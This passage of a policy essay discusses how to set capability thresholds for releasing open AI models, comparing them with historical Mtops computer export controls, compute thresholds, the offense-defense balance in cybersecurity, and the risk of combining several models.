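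The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who called Delangue's claim overstated because attackers such as ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The Firefox result partly supports this criticism. A defender with GLM-5.3 can look for flaws before an attacker does, but once a fix is public, the attacker only needs to write the attack, while the defender has to wait for millions of browsers to update. Defenders gain most where they can act on the model's findings immediately, for example when they scan code before releasing it.

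The Stanford method does not account for a release's help to defenders. The researchers did allow officials to set a threshold above the upper bound if the extra sales were worth more than the applications they gave up, and the same reasoning could justify a release whose help to defenders outweighed its help to attackers. But a developer would need evidence about defenders to make that argument, and a finding that similar models exist doesn't provide it. If defenders already have an equally good open model, the new one adds as little for them as it does for attackers.

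### Single numbers and combined parts

Officials stopped using Mtops because one number could not describe a computer's usefulness and because buyers linked small machines. Both problems have recurred with AI models.

China's draft uses the number of parameters, while the American rule of 2025 used the number of training operations. Khlaaf and colleagues objected in 2024 that such thresholds "falsely correlate" the amount of computing with ability, and later data support them. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a closed model released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴. Kimi K2.5 used about one eighty-sixth as much computing and scored slightly higher, 148.2 against 147.4. (Epoch AI labels the Grok estimate speculative, but the conclusion would change only if the estimate were far too high.) A threshold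 of 10²⁶ would have covered Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* argues more generally that fixed technical thresholds become outdated as the market changes and need repeated adjustment. The second criterion in the Chinese draft, world-leading capabilities, avoids this problem but requires someone to measure those capabilities.

People can also combine models, as they once combined workstations. Suppose a harmful task needs a score of 62 in both planning and programming. One open model scores 65 in planning and 50 in programming, and another scores 45 and 64. Neither can do the task alone, and a developer who tested them separately would place the lower bound below 62. But someone who gives each model the part it does well has both abilities. As with clusters, passing work back and forth takes time and causes errors, so the pair will do worse than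 a single model with both scores. Even so, a lower bound based only on single models will be too low.

The computer precedent also applies to harm, because wide availability made computers harder to control but no less useful to an enemy. An open model that helps people break into hospitals does the same damage whether one developer or ten have published something like it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* applied this reasoning to policy. It opposed banning open models, but argued that this doesn't justify exempting them from requirements to reduce risk. Once an ability is public, the useful measures are mostly those defenders can take, and AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months is an estimate of how long they have to prepare before the next ability becomes public.
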